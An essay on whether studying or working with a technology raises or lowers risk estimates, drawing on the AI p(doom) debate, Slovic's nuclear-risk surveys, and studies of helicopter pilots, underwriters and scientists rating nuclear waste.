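# How expertise and hands-on involvement shift estimates of technological risk

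## The claim that study brings pessimism and practice brings optimism

People who know a technology well can still disagree about how dangerous it is. Some study how it could fail, while others build it, operate it or earn a living from it. Versions of two beliefs keep coming up in arguments over technologies that are hard to control, such as nuclear power, the Space Shuttle, gene splicing and artificial intelligence: that studying a hazard makes people more pessimistic, and that working with the technology makes them more optimistic.

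Both beliefs concern risk estimates, which can be stated probabilities, places in a ranking or ratings on a scale. These are not interchangeable, because someone can put reactors at the top of a list of dangers and still think a serious accident improbable.

In the debate about AI, risk estimates are usually probabilities. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, and people in the field informally call their own probability of such a catastrophe their "p(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts his at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts his at effectively zero. Yampolskiy studies AI safety and LeCun is known for building neural networks, so they fit the claim that study brings pessimism and practice brings optimism. However, it is easy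 to pick two people who fit a claim like this.

### The claim about study

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, that humanity is closer to ensuring its survival this century than to making the future as good as it could be. Part of his evidence was a low extinction estimate from superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate on short-range questions. Seth Herd, who worked in cognitive psychology and neuroscience for two decades before moving to AI alignment (getting advanced AI to pursue the aims people intend), thought this far too optimistic.

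Herd wrote in a comment under the post that "the more people think seriously about this question, the more pessimistic they are." He added that their estimates level off at different points, but almost always far above 10%. He argued that the views of people who have spent longest on alignment should count for much more than those of forecasters who have given it little time, because time spent on a task is the best predictor of success in any endeavour.

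So there is a correlation here and also a recommendation, and the recommendation needs more than the correlation. It needs the extra hours to have made people more accurate. (MacAskill, for his part, answered in the LessWrong copy of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that he had never assumed a risk below 10%. His worked example used 20%, and his own figure was only a little lower.)

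### The claim about practice

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument over AI risk takes place, wrote that people who read the AI safety literature tend to have a high p(doom), while people who read deeply in neuroscience and deep learning, the method of training layered neural networks behind current AI, tend to have a lower one. The contributor granted that some of this might come from who reads what, but attributed most of it to what people learn, claiming that many standard arguments for doom appeal only to those who lack a grounding in how networks and brains work. The contributor's own p(doom) was about 5%.

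Another participant asked what population the contributor was comparing these readers with. The claim looked false to this participant if the comparison was with the general public, and probably false if it was with other academics. The participant guessed that people who know a moderate amount about deep learning worry less than those who know either a little or a lot. If that guess is right, a person could find support for either belief by choosing which two groups to compare. The contributor then narrowed the claim to a small elite with rare knowledge of both fields.

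Reading about deep learning is study, however, not practice. Another LessWrong writer gives a better account of practice, having tried out many ideas for improving AI systems. Most of the ideas failed, had already been done by someone else, or turned out to be more complicated than they seemed. If the writer had avoided this work for fear of speeding up AI, the untested ideas would still have looked promising, and the writer would have been much more worried that human-level AI was imminent. This is a sound way for practice to reduce worry, because it replaces guesses with results. But those results bear on how soon powerful AI will come, and only indirectly on how dangerous it will be.

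### Hazard knowledge and building skill

Much of the disagreement comes from using "expert" both for people with hazard knowledge, meaning knowledge of how a technology could cause harm, and for people skilled in building or running it. A person can have a great deal of either kind of expertise without the other. Involvement is different from both. It means building, operating, managing or regularly using a technology, or depending on it for income or standing. A company's accountant, for example, is involved but may have no technical knowledge.

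People who build technology usually have good conditions for learning their skill. An engineer who trains a network finds out within hours or weeks whether it learned. Conditions are poor for learning about the hazards of rare or unprecedented disasters. In a long essay the following year, *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd drew on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on when to trust expert intuition. Kahneman and Klein named three requirements: an environment with stable regularities, enough practice at recognising them, and quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these requirements, but stock-picking and long-range geopolitical forecasting do not, and Herd thinks the broad questions about alignment don't either.

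That concession weakens the recommendation in his earlier comment. If spending time on a subject improves judgement mainly where feedback is good, someone may think about alignment for ten years, learn every argument in the field, and still give a poorly calibrated probability. The engineer is no better off, because the engineer's excellent feedback was on a different question.

Herd's experience also doesn't fit well with the claim that practice brings optimism. He knows the neuroscience that is supposed to make a reader less likely to accept arguments for doom, but he reports growing steadily more pessimistic since he began working on alignment full-time.

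### Replies to Herd

In the thread under MacAskill's post, a commenter called Arepo asked for a citation. Herd answered that he had no clean one and doubted that one existed, and that he was relying on the many individual opinions and surveys he had looked at.

Arepo's main objection was that people who already find AI frightening are more likely to take up alignment, while people who look into the argument and reject it have little reason to say so publicly, so nobody knows how many there are. Herd had partly anticipated this by conceding that worried people are drawn to the field and are then subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes.

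Arepo also doubted that the pattern held inside AI safety. Several organisations that do practical safety work, including FAR.AI, Epoch and the UK's AI Security Institute, seemed to Arepo to take their problems very seriously without giving much credence to extinction. Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, disagreed about the AI Security Institute. He pointed out that its job advertisements mention loss of control over AI, and said he knew people there whose estimates were well above 10%. Arepo replied that the advertisements list loss of control alongside chemical weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. Neither had figures for what the staff believe. A safety organisation can employ both alarmed and unalarmed people, and its subject matter alone does not show which are in the majority.

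David Mathers, a superforecaster, questioned Herd's idea that the field's culture protects it. Many people in alignment belong to the rationalist community or read its writing, and that community values changing one's mind in response to evidence. Mathers said that it is also a small group with a strong sense of superiority to outsiders, and that belief in high AI risk is fairly central to its identity. Groups like that seldom judge their central beliefs dispassionately. But he added that his own estimate had recently moved towards the community's, though it was still far below 50%.

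Herd told Arepo he was most convinced by how rarely people who argue for a low p(doom) engage with the strongest arguments for risk. Arepo called this special pleading, arguing that by Herd's standard a sceptic's view has no weight until the sceptic has absorbed an enormous literature written mostly by believers.

### How filtering produces agreement

In his essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell had described how such a situation can arise whether or not the believers are right. A user called Noosphere89 reposted the essay's central passage on LessWrong in September 2025.

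Trammell considers people who encounter an unusual claim, such as "AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money" or "Sikhism is true". They hear a first round of arguments. How compelling a round seems to each person depends on its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who find the round weak stop there, while those who find it strong enough raise an objection and hear a second round in reply, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people left are believers, because only those who found the early arguments compelling heard the later ones.

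Suppose a thousand people begin a five-step argument, and at each step 30% of those still reading reject that step and stop reading.

| Step | Readers who reach it | Reject it and stop | Accept it | Share of those who reach it who end up convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 17% |
| 2 | 700 | 210 | 490 | 24% |
| 3 | 490 | 147 | 343 | 34% |
| 4 | 343 | 103 | 240 | 49% |
| 5 | 240 | 72 | 168 | 70% |

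The 168 people who finish the whole argument all accept it. The other 832 considered it and rejected it. A survey of "people who have studied the full argument" would therefore find unanimous agreement. In the last column, belief rises steadily with depth of study, as Herd described, entirely because of where people stopped.

Sceptics look less credible to believers than they should. The 832 left for five different reasons, and at every step 70% of the readers thought the reason for leaving was mistaken. A believer can therefore truthfully say of each sceptic that most people who considered that sceptic's objection rejected it. Herd's strongest evidence is that optimists miss the important points, and a believer in this example would see the same thing. The observation might still be correct. Some critics do argue badly, and one commenter under Trammell's passage said they came to believe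 in AI risk over four years partly by reading critics who seemed not to have understood the main points. Noosphere89 accepted this as evidence, but only limited evidence, because the filter is so hard to remove.

Leaving early does not have to mean failing to understand, either. *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) defends people who refuse to accept an argument even though they cannot refute it. Its author expected to be able to out-argue most uneducated people whether the conclusion was true or false, so such people do well to be stubborn.

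The thousand readers cannot settle whether the argument is sound. The 17% figure would help, since it is the share of everyone who started, but in real debates nobody records who started.

### Would a mistaken field change its mind?

Herd responded to the concern about selection by arguing that its effect should wear off. Worried people enter the field but then meet every argument for optimism. If their worries were wrong, a substantial number should be moving away from them, and he did not see that happening.

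The proposed test is fair, and it counts against one explanation. In Trammell's simplest model, the 168 believers are ordinary people who happened to find five arguments convincing. A sixth step, such as a good counterargument, should change the minds of about 30% of them, or some 50 people. A commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* thought this unrealistic, because committed believers in minority views are notoriously hard to persuade. The commenter concluded that chance filtering cannot fully explain mistaken groups, and that some systematic bias must keep their members convinced.

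But if bias can keep people in a mistaken group, a lack of defectors does not show that the group is right. Arepo offered to bet that people in climate change, national defence and many other causes also tend to arrive worried and seldom leave because they have become less worried. The list included both pronatalism and antinatalism, and the world cannot urgently need both more births and fewer. So if Arepo is right, a group can keep its members and still be wrong.

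Herd had already answered this in his original comment, arguing that bias has less effect as people consider more evidence and arguments, but his later reading of the research contradicted that answer. In his 2026 essay, he reports that subject knowledge, intelligence and skill do not usually reduce confirmation bias, because they help people defend a conclusion as well as correct it. He describes an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which the participants with the strongest political beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their side and used most of the extra time to find fault with those arguments.

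The evidence is mixed on whether people in the field do hold steady at a high figure. An older survey of AI safety researchers, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, had medians of 20% and 30% on its two questions, which is above 10% but well short of "almost universally far above" it. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of the most detailed analyses of the risk, estimated it at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% in 2022. Herd predicts revisions in that direction, and this one took Carlsmith past 10%, the lowest estimate Herd thinks is viable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who worked on the same question with at least as much care, was above 90%. Herd himself noted in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that the institute's estimate differs from that of almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the subject, including long-serving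 researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano.

So the evidence that Herd and his critics could produce does not pass his test. Passing it would take a record of what people believed when they entered alignment, what they believed years later, and what happened to those who left. By 2026 Herd was treating strong disagreement among experts as a sign that most of them are overconfident. When a commenter on *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* proposed "nobody knows" as the default answer, he agreed.

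### Four explanations and the evidence that separates them

If safety specialists do give higher risk estimates than builders, at least four things could cause the gap, and more than one can operate at once.

A learning effect is a change in a person's estimate caused by study or experience. The change need not make the estimate more accurate. For example, an engineer who works beside a machine for twenty years without an accident may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

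A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who joins, stays or answers, rather than by what they learned. It affects builders as much as specialists. One LessWrong writer warned that if people worried about AI stay out of ordinary AI research, the field will reach a consensus that there is nothing to worry about, even though nobody in it has changed their mind.

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. It is mostly unconscious and is not the same as lying. Builders' motives probably include salary, pride in their work and a wish for a bright future. Herd points out that pessimists have motives too, such as loyalty to a group or an identity as someone willing to confront doom. He tried to estimate how far bias accumulates as a person chooses evidence, weighs it, remembers it and hears it from friends. He estimated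 that a fairly careful scientist whose evidence justified a probability of 50% would end up near 69%, though he admits that several of his inputs are wild guesses.

The last explanation is that people mean different things by "risk". MacAskill's "not surviving" includes any early event that locks in a future of almost no value, even if humans live through it, while many forecasts concern extinction alone. The time period also matters, since the chance of an event within a hundred years cannot exceed its chance over all time. The choice of summary figure can also mislead. The two LessWrong debaters who argued about deep learning were looking at the same survey of AI researchers, but the one who thought experts were worried had the mean (14%) in mind, while the other had the median (5%).

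Four kinds of evidence help to tell these apart.

**Group comparison** is the least expensive method. A researcher asks specialists, builders and the public the same question and compares their answers. This can establish that a gap exists but not what caused it, because learning, selection and motivated reasoning can all produce the same gap, as the example of the thousand readers showed.

**Before-and-after measurement** follows the same people through a period of study or work. This lets the researcher separate changes in their beliefs from the views they arrived with, provided those who drop out are also tracked. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this on a small scale when they had 22 concerned and sceptical forecasters work through their disagreement about AI together, and neither side moved much towards the other. When beliefs do change, the cause may be new colleagues, a new salary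 or events in the news rather than the study or work itself.

A lack of change is also ambiguous, because people with different starting beliefs can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree widely. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, it should raise one person's estimate of catastrophe from 1% to about 2%, and another's from 30% to about 46%. Herd cites a formal proof that when a researcher knows only people's likely motives and not their prior beliefs, any apparent motivated reasoning could equally have come from an unbiased person with different prior beliefs.

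Random assignment deals with much of the self-selection problem because the researcher decides who studies the hazard and who uses the machine, so the groups start out alike on average. In Trammell's thought experiment, randomly chosen people are made to hear every argument, and most remain unconvinced. Random assignment can also isolate the effects of motives and wording. In an experiment by Dawson and colleagues that Herd describes, about 50% of participants looked properly for evidence against a rule when it implied that they might die early, compared with about 15% otherwise. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that its survey of AI researchers gave people randomly chosen versions of a question about catastrophe, and the median for each version was 5% or 10%. But researchers cannot randomly assign a twenty-year career, so experiments of this kind test brief exposure and cannot show how a long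 career affects estimates of risk.

**Comparison with outcomes** is the only one of the four that directly tests who was right. A group can be pessimistic entirely because of selection and still be correct. But outcomes are slow to arrive when the harm is rare. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, whom Aldred quoted in the thread under MacAskill's post, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening. If that is the chance in each year, the average wait is 50 years, and there is a more than 80% chance that nothing happens in the first ten. It takes just over 34 years for the chance that the catastrophe has happened to pass 50%. Until the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who says "close to zero" every year will have a better record than one who gives the correct figure.

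## Nuclear power: how experts and the public rated its risk

In the 1970s commercial reactors were new and serious accidents were rare, so nobody could judge the danger of nuclear power from its accident record. Engineers instead calculated the chance of a disaster from models, and much of the American public did not believe their results. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at Decision Research, a research firm in Oregon, set out to measure the disagreement. Their studies became the standard evidence that experts and lay people see risk differently.

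### Thirty hazards and four groups

*Rating the Risks* (1979) compared how four groups rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, surgery, swimming, spray cans and nuclear power. Three of the groups were lay people from Eugene, Oregon: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club (a service club for business and professional people). The fourth group was 15 experts from around the country who worked professionally on risk assessment, including a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biologist and a government regulator of hazardous materials.

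The researchers chose these experts for their work on risk in general, not for any role in the nuclear industry. The experts had hazard knowledge, but they worried much less about nuclear power than the students did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if studying hazards made people pessimistic.

Each participant ranked the 30 items by risk, then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it. A score of 12 meant an item was 20% riskier, and 200 meant it was 20 times as risky. The results are ratings and rankings, and no participant stated a probability in this part of the study.

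| Group | People | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest of 30) | Correlation of ratings with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 30 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 25 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 15 | 20 | 0.92 |

The three lay groups agreed about much of the list, rating motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns very risky, and vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football fairly safe. But the Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places lower than the other two groups did. It also thought pesticides and spray cans much safer. The researchers recruited all three groups as lay people, so something other than expertise in risk can make people rank nuclear power much lower.

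Experts ranked electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays higher for risk than lay people did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much lower. They differed from lay people in opposite directions on X-rays and nuclear power, although both involve radiation. The rankings give only the relative order of the 30 hazards, so they cannot show whether either group was less worried overall.

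### Deaths, disasters and dread

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards and correlated them with the ratings (last column of the table). The square of each correlation is the share of the variation in the ratings that goes along with variation in annual deaths, which is about 85% for the experts and between 25% and 38% for the lay groups. The experts seemed to use "risk" to mean annual deaths.

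The death estimate that makes experts look accurate about nuclear power itself depended on expert opinion. Statisticians can count deaths from handguns or airline crashes, but the figure for nuclear power rested on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. An expert whose rating matched that figure was therefore mostly agreeing with other experts' calculations.

League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk, even though they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. Their ranking therefore did not simply reflect an overestimate of how many people reactors kill.

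Their answers about disastrous years help to explain this. The researchers asked how many times more deaths than average each hazard would cause if next year were particularly disastrous, then multiplied each answer by that person's estimate for an average year to get an expected toll. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government assessment from 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the next year were about 2,000,000 to 1 if 100 reactors were running. The comparison is a little unfair to the respondents, since "prompt" deaths leave out people who die of cancer years later.

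Slovic and his colleagues thought this potential for disaster might explain most or all of the gap between nuclear power's death figures and its risk ratings. It explained less about the ratings of the other hazards on the list, because few of them can kill thousands of people at once.

All four groups also rated the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how familiar it is and how much they dread it. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale, seeing its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They rated X-rays and non-nuclear electric power much more favorably. A factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated ratings, reduced the nine qualities to two dimensions. Hazards high on the first seemed new, poorly understood and involuntary, while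 those high on the second seemed likely to kill, often in large numbers, if anything went wrong.

The experts' ratings of these qualities were close to everyone else's. They too placed nuclear power among the dreaded and catastrophic technologies, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. For League members and students, a combination of dread, lethality and expected deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the risk ratings with a correlation of 0.95. So the groups largely agreed about what nuclear power was like but disagreed about whether those features should count as risk.

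Later work complicates the view that experts judge risk by counting deaths while the public judges it by dread. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed one of the Oregon group's classic data sets and found that expected deaths did affect people's risk ratings, alongside catastrophic potential, immediacy and effects on future generations. The benefits people thought they got from a technology also affected their ratings. If that holds for experts too, someone who earns a living from reactors could rate them as less risky than a neighbour does, even if the two agree about every possible accident.

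### Answering different questions

Suppose one technology kills 50 people every year. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 50,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both kill 50 people a year on average. Two people who agree on all these numbers can still rate the risks differently. Someone who takes "risk" to mean average annual deaths should give both technologies the same rating, while someone who takes it to mean how bad things could get should rate the second far higher.

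Choosing a measure also involves a judgement about what matters. In Science News' *Risky Business*, Slovic points out that analysts can express the danger of radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in buildings, as deaths per million people or as years of life lost. Counting years gives more weight to the deaths of the young. Averages can also confuse people. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) mentions a calculation that each takeoff or landing in an airliner shortens a passenger's life expectancy by 15 minutes, but each passenger either survives and loses nothing, or dies and almost certainly loses far more than that.

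Different meanings of "risk" can explain only part of the dispute over nuclear power, because the two sides also made conflicting predictions about accidents. Opponents expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. The industry thought a major accident was extremely unlikely and expected several layers of safety systems to limit the damage if one happened.

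### How each side could be wrong

*Facts vs. Fears* offers a reason to distrust the public's predictions. People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily remember or imagine an example (the availability heuristic). News coverage and the association with nuclear weapons made reactor disasters easy to imagine. Even an engineer who tried to reassure an audience by explaining why each possible leak from a nuclear waste store was improbable might leave them thinking that more could go wrong than they had realised.

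But Slovic and colleagues had equally good reasons to distrust the experts. In one experiment, they showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each would cause. Some students saw a version with three main branches missing. The share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with around 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In another experiment, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

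Reactor safety analysis relied on the same kinds of judgement. Analysts had to list the ways a reactor could fail and estimate how far off their own figures might be. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 praised its advances but wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated".

John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued that reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis is much larger than the tiny accident probability it produces. For example, suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake.

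Slovic and his colleagues concluded that the gap between experts and the public did not show which side was more accurate. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did not settle the question, because some people took it as proof that a catastrophe was possible and others as proof that the safety systems worked. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 was far worse. It killed about 30 people within a few months, and projections of later cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands. That is well below the 100,000 deaths that a quarter of the Oregon respondents had expected in a disastrous year, but they were right that a major accident would happen within their lifetimes. The American safety study had not covered the type of Soviet reactor that exploded, so the accident is a poor test of the experts' figures.

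### Rowe and Wright's review

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that the two groups judged risk differently, although that difference was widely accepted by then. They also found little evidence that experts were more accurate.

This verdict is surprising given the gap between first and twentieth place, but the expert group was only fifteen people from several professions. That is weak evidence about experts in general and even weaker evidence about nuclear specialists. In later studies, the experts differed from the lay participants in many ways besides expertise, and some of those differences are associated with lower risk ratings regardless of training.

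*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) sets out these criticisms in detail. None of the nine studies had matched experts and lay people on age, sex, education, culture and social position, and several gave little or no detail about their participants. Most never checked anyone's accuracy. Rowe and Wright also questioned the label "expert", since a person may be given it because of their job rather than a record of good judgement.

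In a later study of the millennium bug, the computer failure that many people feared at the start of 2000, the experts and lay participants differed greatly in sex, age and education. Men made up 93% of the computer experts but 63% of the lay participants. The experts were ten years younger on average, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41% of the lay participants.

A difference in the proportion of men can make experts' average ratings lower than the public's even if expertise has no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that men rate a hazard at 40 out of 100 and women rate it at 60, regardless of training. A group of experts that is 93% male would average about 41, and a public sample that is 63% male would average about 47. A researcher might attribute the gap to the experts' knowledge, although it came entirely from the proportion of men in each group.

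Matching the groups also has a drawback. If most computer experts are young, highly educated men, a sample with equal numbers of men and women will not represent computer experts very well.

### The white male effect

Risk ratings differ greatly by sex and race. In the early 1990s Slovic and his colleagues split a US survey by race and gender. White men rated hazards from nuclear waste to street drugs as much less threatening than white women and people of other races did. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who gave extremely low ratings. These men also trusted experts more and were more opposed to giving the public a say in government decisions about risk.

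Melissa Finucane, also at Decision Research, tested the effect again with 1,204 American adults and a broader sample of non-white people. Science News reported that women and non-white people rated every risk to themselves and their families higher than white men did, and nearly every risk to the public. White men were also more likely to disagree that they had little control over risks to their health. Finucane concluded that white men worry less partly because they have more social power. The psychologist Margo Wilson objected that the data did not rule out a biological explanation, and wanted comparisons within groups that shared a culture.

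Their dispute over the cause of the effect makes little difference to Rowe and Wright's point. Most of the technical experts whom American researchers could recruit in those decades were white men, so a panel of them would probably have given lower ratings than a cross-section of the public even if none of them had studied risk. The Harvard Center for Risk Analysis found that among scientists, too, women rated a number of potential hazards as riskier than men did, so scientific training evidently does not remove the difference between the sexes.

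Demography, however, doesn't explain the whole 1979 result. A group that gives lower ratings to nearly everything will still rank the hazards in roughly the same order. The Oregon experts ranked them differently, placing X-rays and surgery higher and nuclear power lower, and their order closely followed the death statistics. Knowledge of those statistics explains this more simply than sex does. Demography could more easily explain part of the drop for nuclear power, because opinions on reactors were tied to politics and trust in institutions, and the Active Club showed a smaller drop without any expertise.

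### Underwriters and helicopter pilots

Only one earlier study had tested how accurately experts and lay people judge the size of risks, and it used the same kind of mixed panel of 15. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (2002), by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, compared a larger group of experts, all life underwriters, with a lay group of university students. Life underwriters assess how likely insurance applicants are to die.

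The researchers also changed the question. People asked to rate "risk" can mix in dread or unfairness, as the Oregon participants probably did. Wright and his colleagues instead asked how often people die of various conditions, how likely someone with a condition is to die of it, and how many times deadlier one condition is than another. These questions have numerical answers and are close to what underwriters deal with at work.

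The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order, but they overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated how much that chance differed between conditions. For example, if one disease kills 100 times as many people as another, someone who underestimates the difference might say 20 times. Lay people in the older American studies made a similar mistake when they judged that accidents kill about as many people as diseases do, although diseases killed about 15 times as many.

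When both groups answered the same factual question, most of the supposed gap between experts and lay people did not appear. The underwriters still did somewhat better, so the study does not show that expertise is useless. Because the lay people were students, the study also did not separate the effect of expertise from the effects of age and working life.

Thomson and her colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by studying experienced and trainee helicopter pilots. All 64 were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school. The 36 experienced pilots averaged 2,412 flight hours, and the 28 trainees averaged 55. Everyone rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100.

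Experienced pilots gave clearly lower ratings than trainees to five of the 13 incidents. They rated electrical failures at 30 and lightning strikes at 49, for example, while trainees rated them at 50 and 69. Differences on the other eight were small, with the experienced pilots higher on four and lower on four. The experienced pilots' ratings also matched the true relative frequency of the incidents better. Four of the five incidents they rated clearly lower were among the rarest, so their lower concern seems to come partly from learning.

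The researchers also described five flying situations and asked each pilot to choose between a cautious option and a risky one. Pilots with more flying hours tended to choose the risky option more often, which the researchers thought might reflect overconfidence. With experience, pilots can apparently get better at judging which failures are common but also become too willing to take chances.

The gap remained after the study matched the groups by sex, schooling and background, which counts against explaining every such gap by demographic differences. But the study could not match the groups on age, and their average ages were 34 and 23. It also compared trainees with men who had stayed in the job for about ten years, and some of the trainees would probably leave before then.

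Pilots get more feedback on accidents than reactor analysts do. After every accident, a committee investigates, estimates how much each cause contributed, and sends its report to all units. Thomson and her colleagues drew on a framework by Fergus Bolger and George Wright, which holds that for experts to judge well, they need good feedback and a task that resembles their daily work. Kahneman and Klein also require good feedback. In the 1970s, reactor engineers had almost none on meltdowns.

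### Responsibility for a risk

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, disputed much of the Oregon account. He argued that novelty has little effect on how people perceive risk, that researchers had measured dread badly, and that their model left most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. On his reading of the evidence, experts perceive most risks much as the public does, but they rate the risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller.

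That would make involvement more important than knowledge. A Swedish study from 1994 seems to support him. According to CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a summary from a European project on disasters, experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard from nuclear technology as low but rated radon as high as the public did. Their knowledge of radiation applied to both, but radon comes from the ground and is not produced by any industry.

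An expert who had no stake in the nuclear industry and simply counted deaths would also rate radon high and reactors low, because radon is a major cause of lung cancer and routine nuclear operations kill very few people. None of these studies compared people who had the same knowledge but different responsibilities, or followed anyone who took charge of a risk. No one asked the 15 experts of 1979 what they had thought of nuclear power before they trained, so we can't tell whether training led them to rank it twentieth.

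## Nuclear waste and nanomaterials: where scientists differ among themselves

Comparing scientists with one another removes much of the difference in education that complicates comparisons between experts and the public. Surveys and interviews about nuclear waste, toxic chemicals and nanomaterials (materials engineered at the scale of atoms and molecules) suggest that biologists and engineers see the same hazards differently, as do professors and company employees. The reasons are harder to establish because scientists choose both their field and their employer.

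### Nuclear waste in Colorado and New Mexico

Around 1990, people in Colorado and New Mexico were fighting over what to do with waste from federal nuclear facilities. *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) analysed a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers in the two states. The researchers drew the sample at random from members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and about two-thirds of the people they wrote to replied (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, 1991). The sample covered physics, chemistry, geology, biology, medicine and engineering. Respondents rated the risk of each stage, from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently, on a five-point scale from "extreme risk" to "no risk".

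Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. One possible reason is that biologists learn what radiation does to living tissue. But the life scientists also saw more environmental risk of every kind, and they objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent. Knowing how radiation damages cells would not explain that objection, so some of the gap probably comes from values, which scientists may learn in their discipline or already hold when they choose it.

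Barke and Jenkins-Smith also found that scientists at universities and in state or local government rated nuclear risks higher than business consultants, federal scientists and scientists at private research laboratories did. The difference held regardless of field, so biologists working at universities and engineers working for companies doesn't fully explain it.

Profit alone doesn't explain the pattern, because federal scientists leaned the same way as private ones. Both states had large federal facilities that made or used nuclear materials, so involvement in nuclear work may be a better explanation. That would fit Sjöberg's view that experts play down the risks they are responsible for managing. But a physicist who already thinks nuclear waste is manageable is more likely to take a job at a nuclear laboratory, and one who works there may learn things about storage that a professor doesn't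 know. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), which also used a sample from these two states, found that male scientists saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than female scientists did. If the life sciences had a larger share of women, that could explain part of the difference between fields.

### A test of radiation knowledge

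Jenkins-Smith and his colleagues also tried to measure hazard knowledge directly by asking people to agree or disagree with three statements: that man-made radiation had produced new species, that man-made and natural radiation have the same effects, and that the body can repair tissue damaged by radiation. They counted it as correct to disagree with the first and agree with the other two. They gave the same test to four other groups.

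| Group | People | Average score out of 3 | Rated permanent storage "extreme" or "a lot of" risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 1,011 | 2.27 | 25% |
| State legislators | 98 | 1.41 | 27% |
| Business association members | 821 | 1.46 | 35% |
| General public | 1,098 | 0.87 | 56% |
| Sierra Club members | 947 | 1.35 | 69% |

Within every group, people with higher scores saw less risk in nuclear waste. Among scientists, this held after the researchers allowed for age, income, education, politics, trust and general beliefs about the environment. The link was only a little over half as strong as the one between perceived risk and trust in spokespeople for nuclear power plants.

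Knowledge can't explain why business people and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, rated the risks of nuclear waste differently. Their average knowledge scores were almost the same, but Sierra Club members were about twice as likely to give permanent storage one of the two highest risk ratings.

The test was also a flawed measure of hazard knowledge. All three correct answers are reassuring, so someone relaxed about radiation could score well by guessing. A toxicologist would get no credit for knowing a great deal about the doses at which tissue cannot recover. Some 6% of the scientists lost a point on the repair question but explained in the margin that they had been thinking of high doses, though changing those answers made no difference to the results. A scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, which paid for the study and worked for the US Department of Energy,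 helped to write the questions. The test measured whether people held some common misconceptions, and most of the scientists didn't. The finding that knowledge goes with lower concern therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that life scientists were more concerned.

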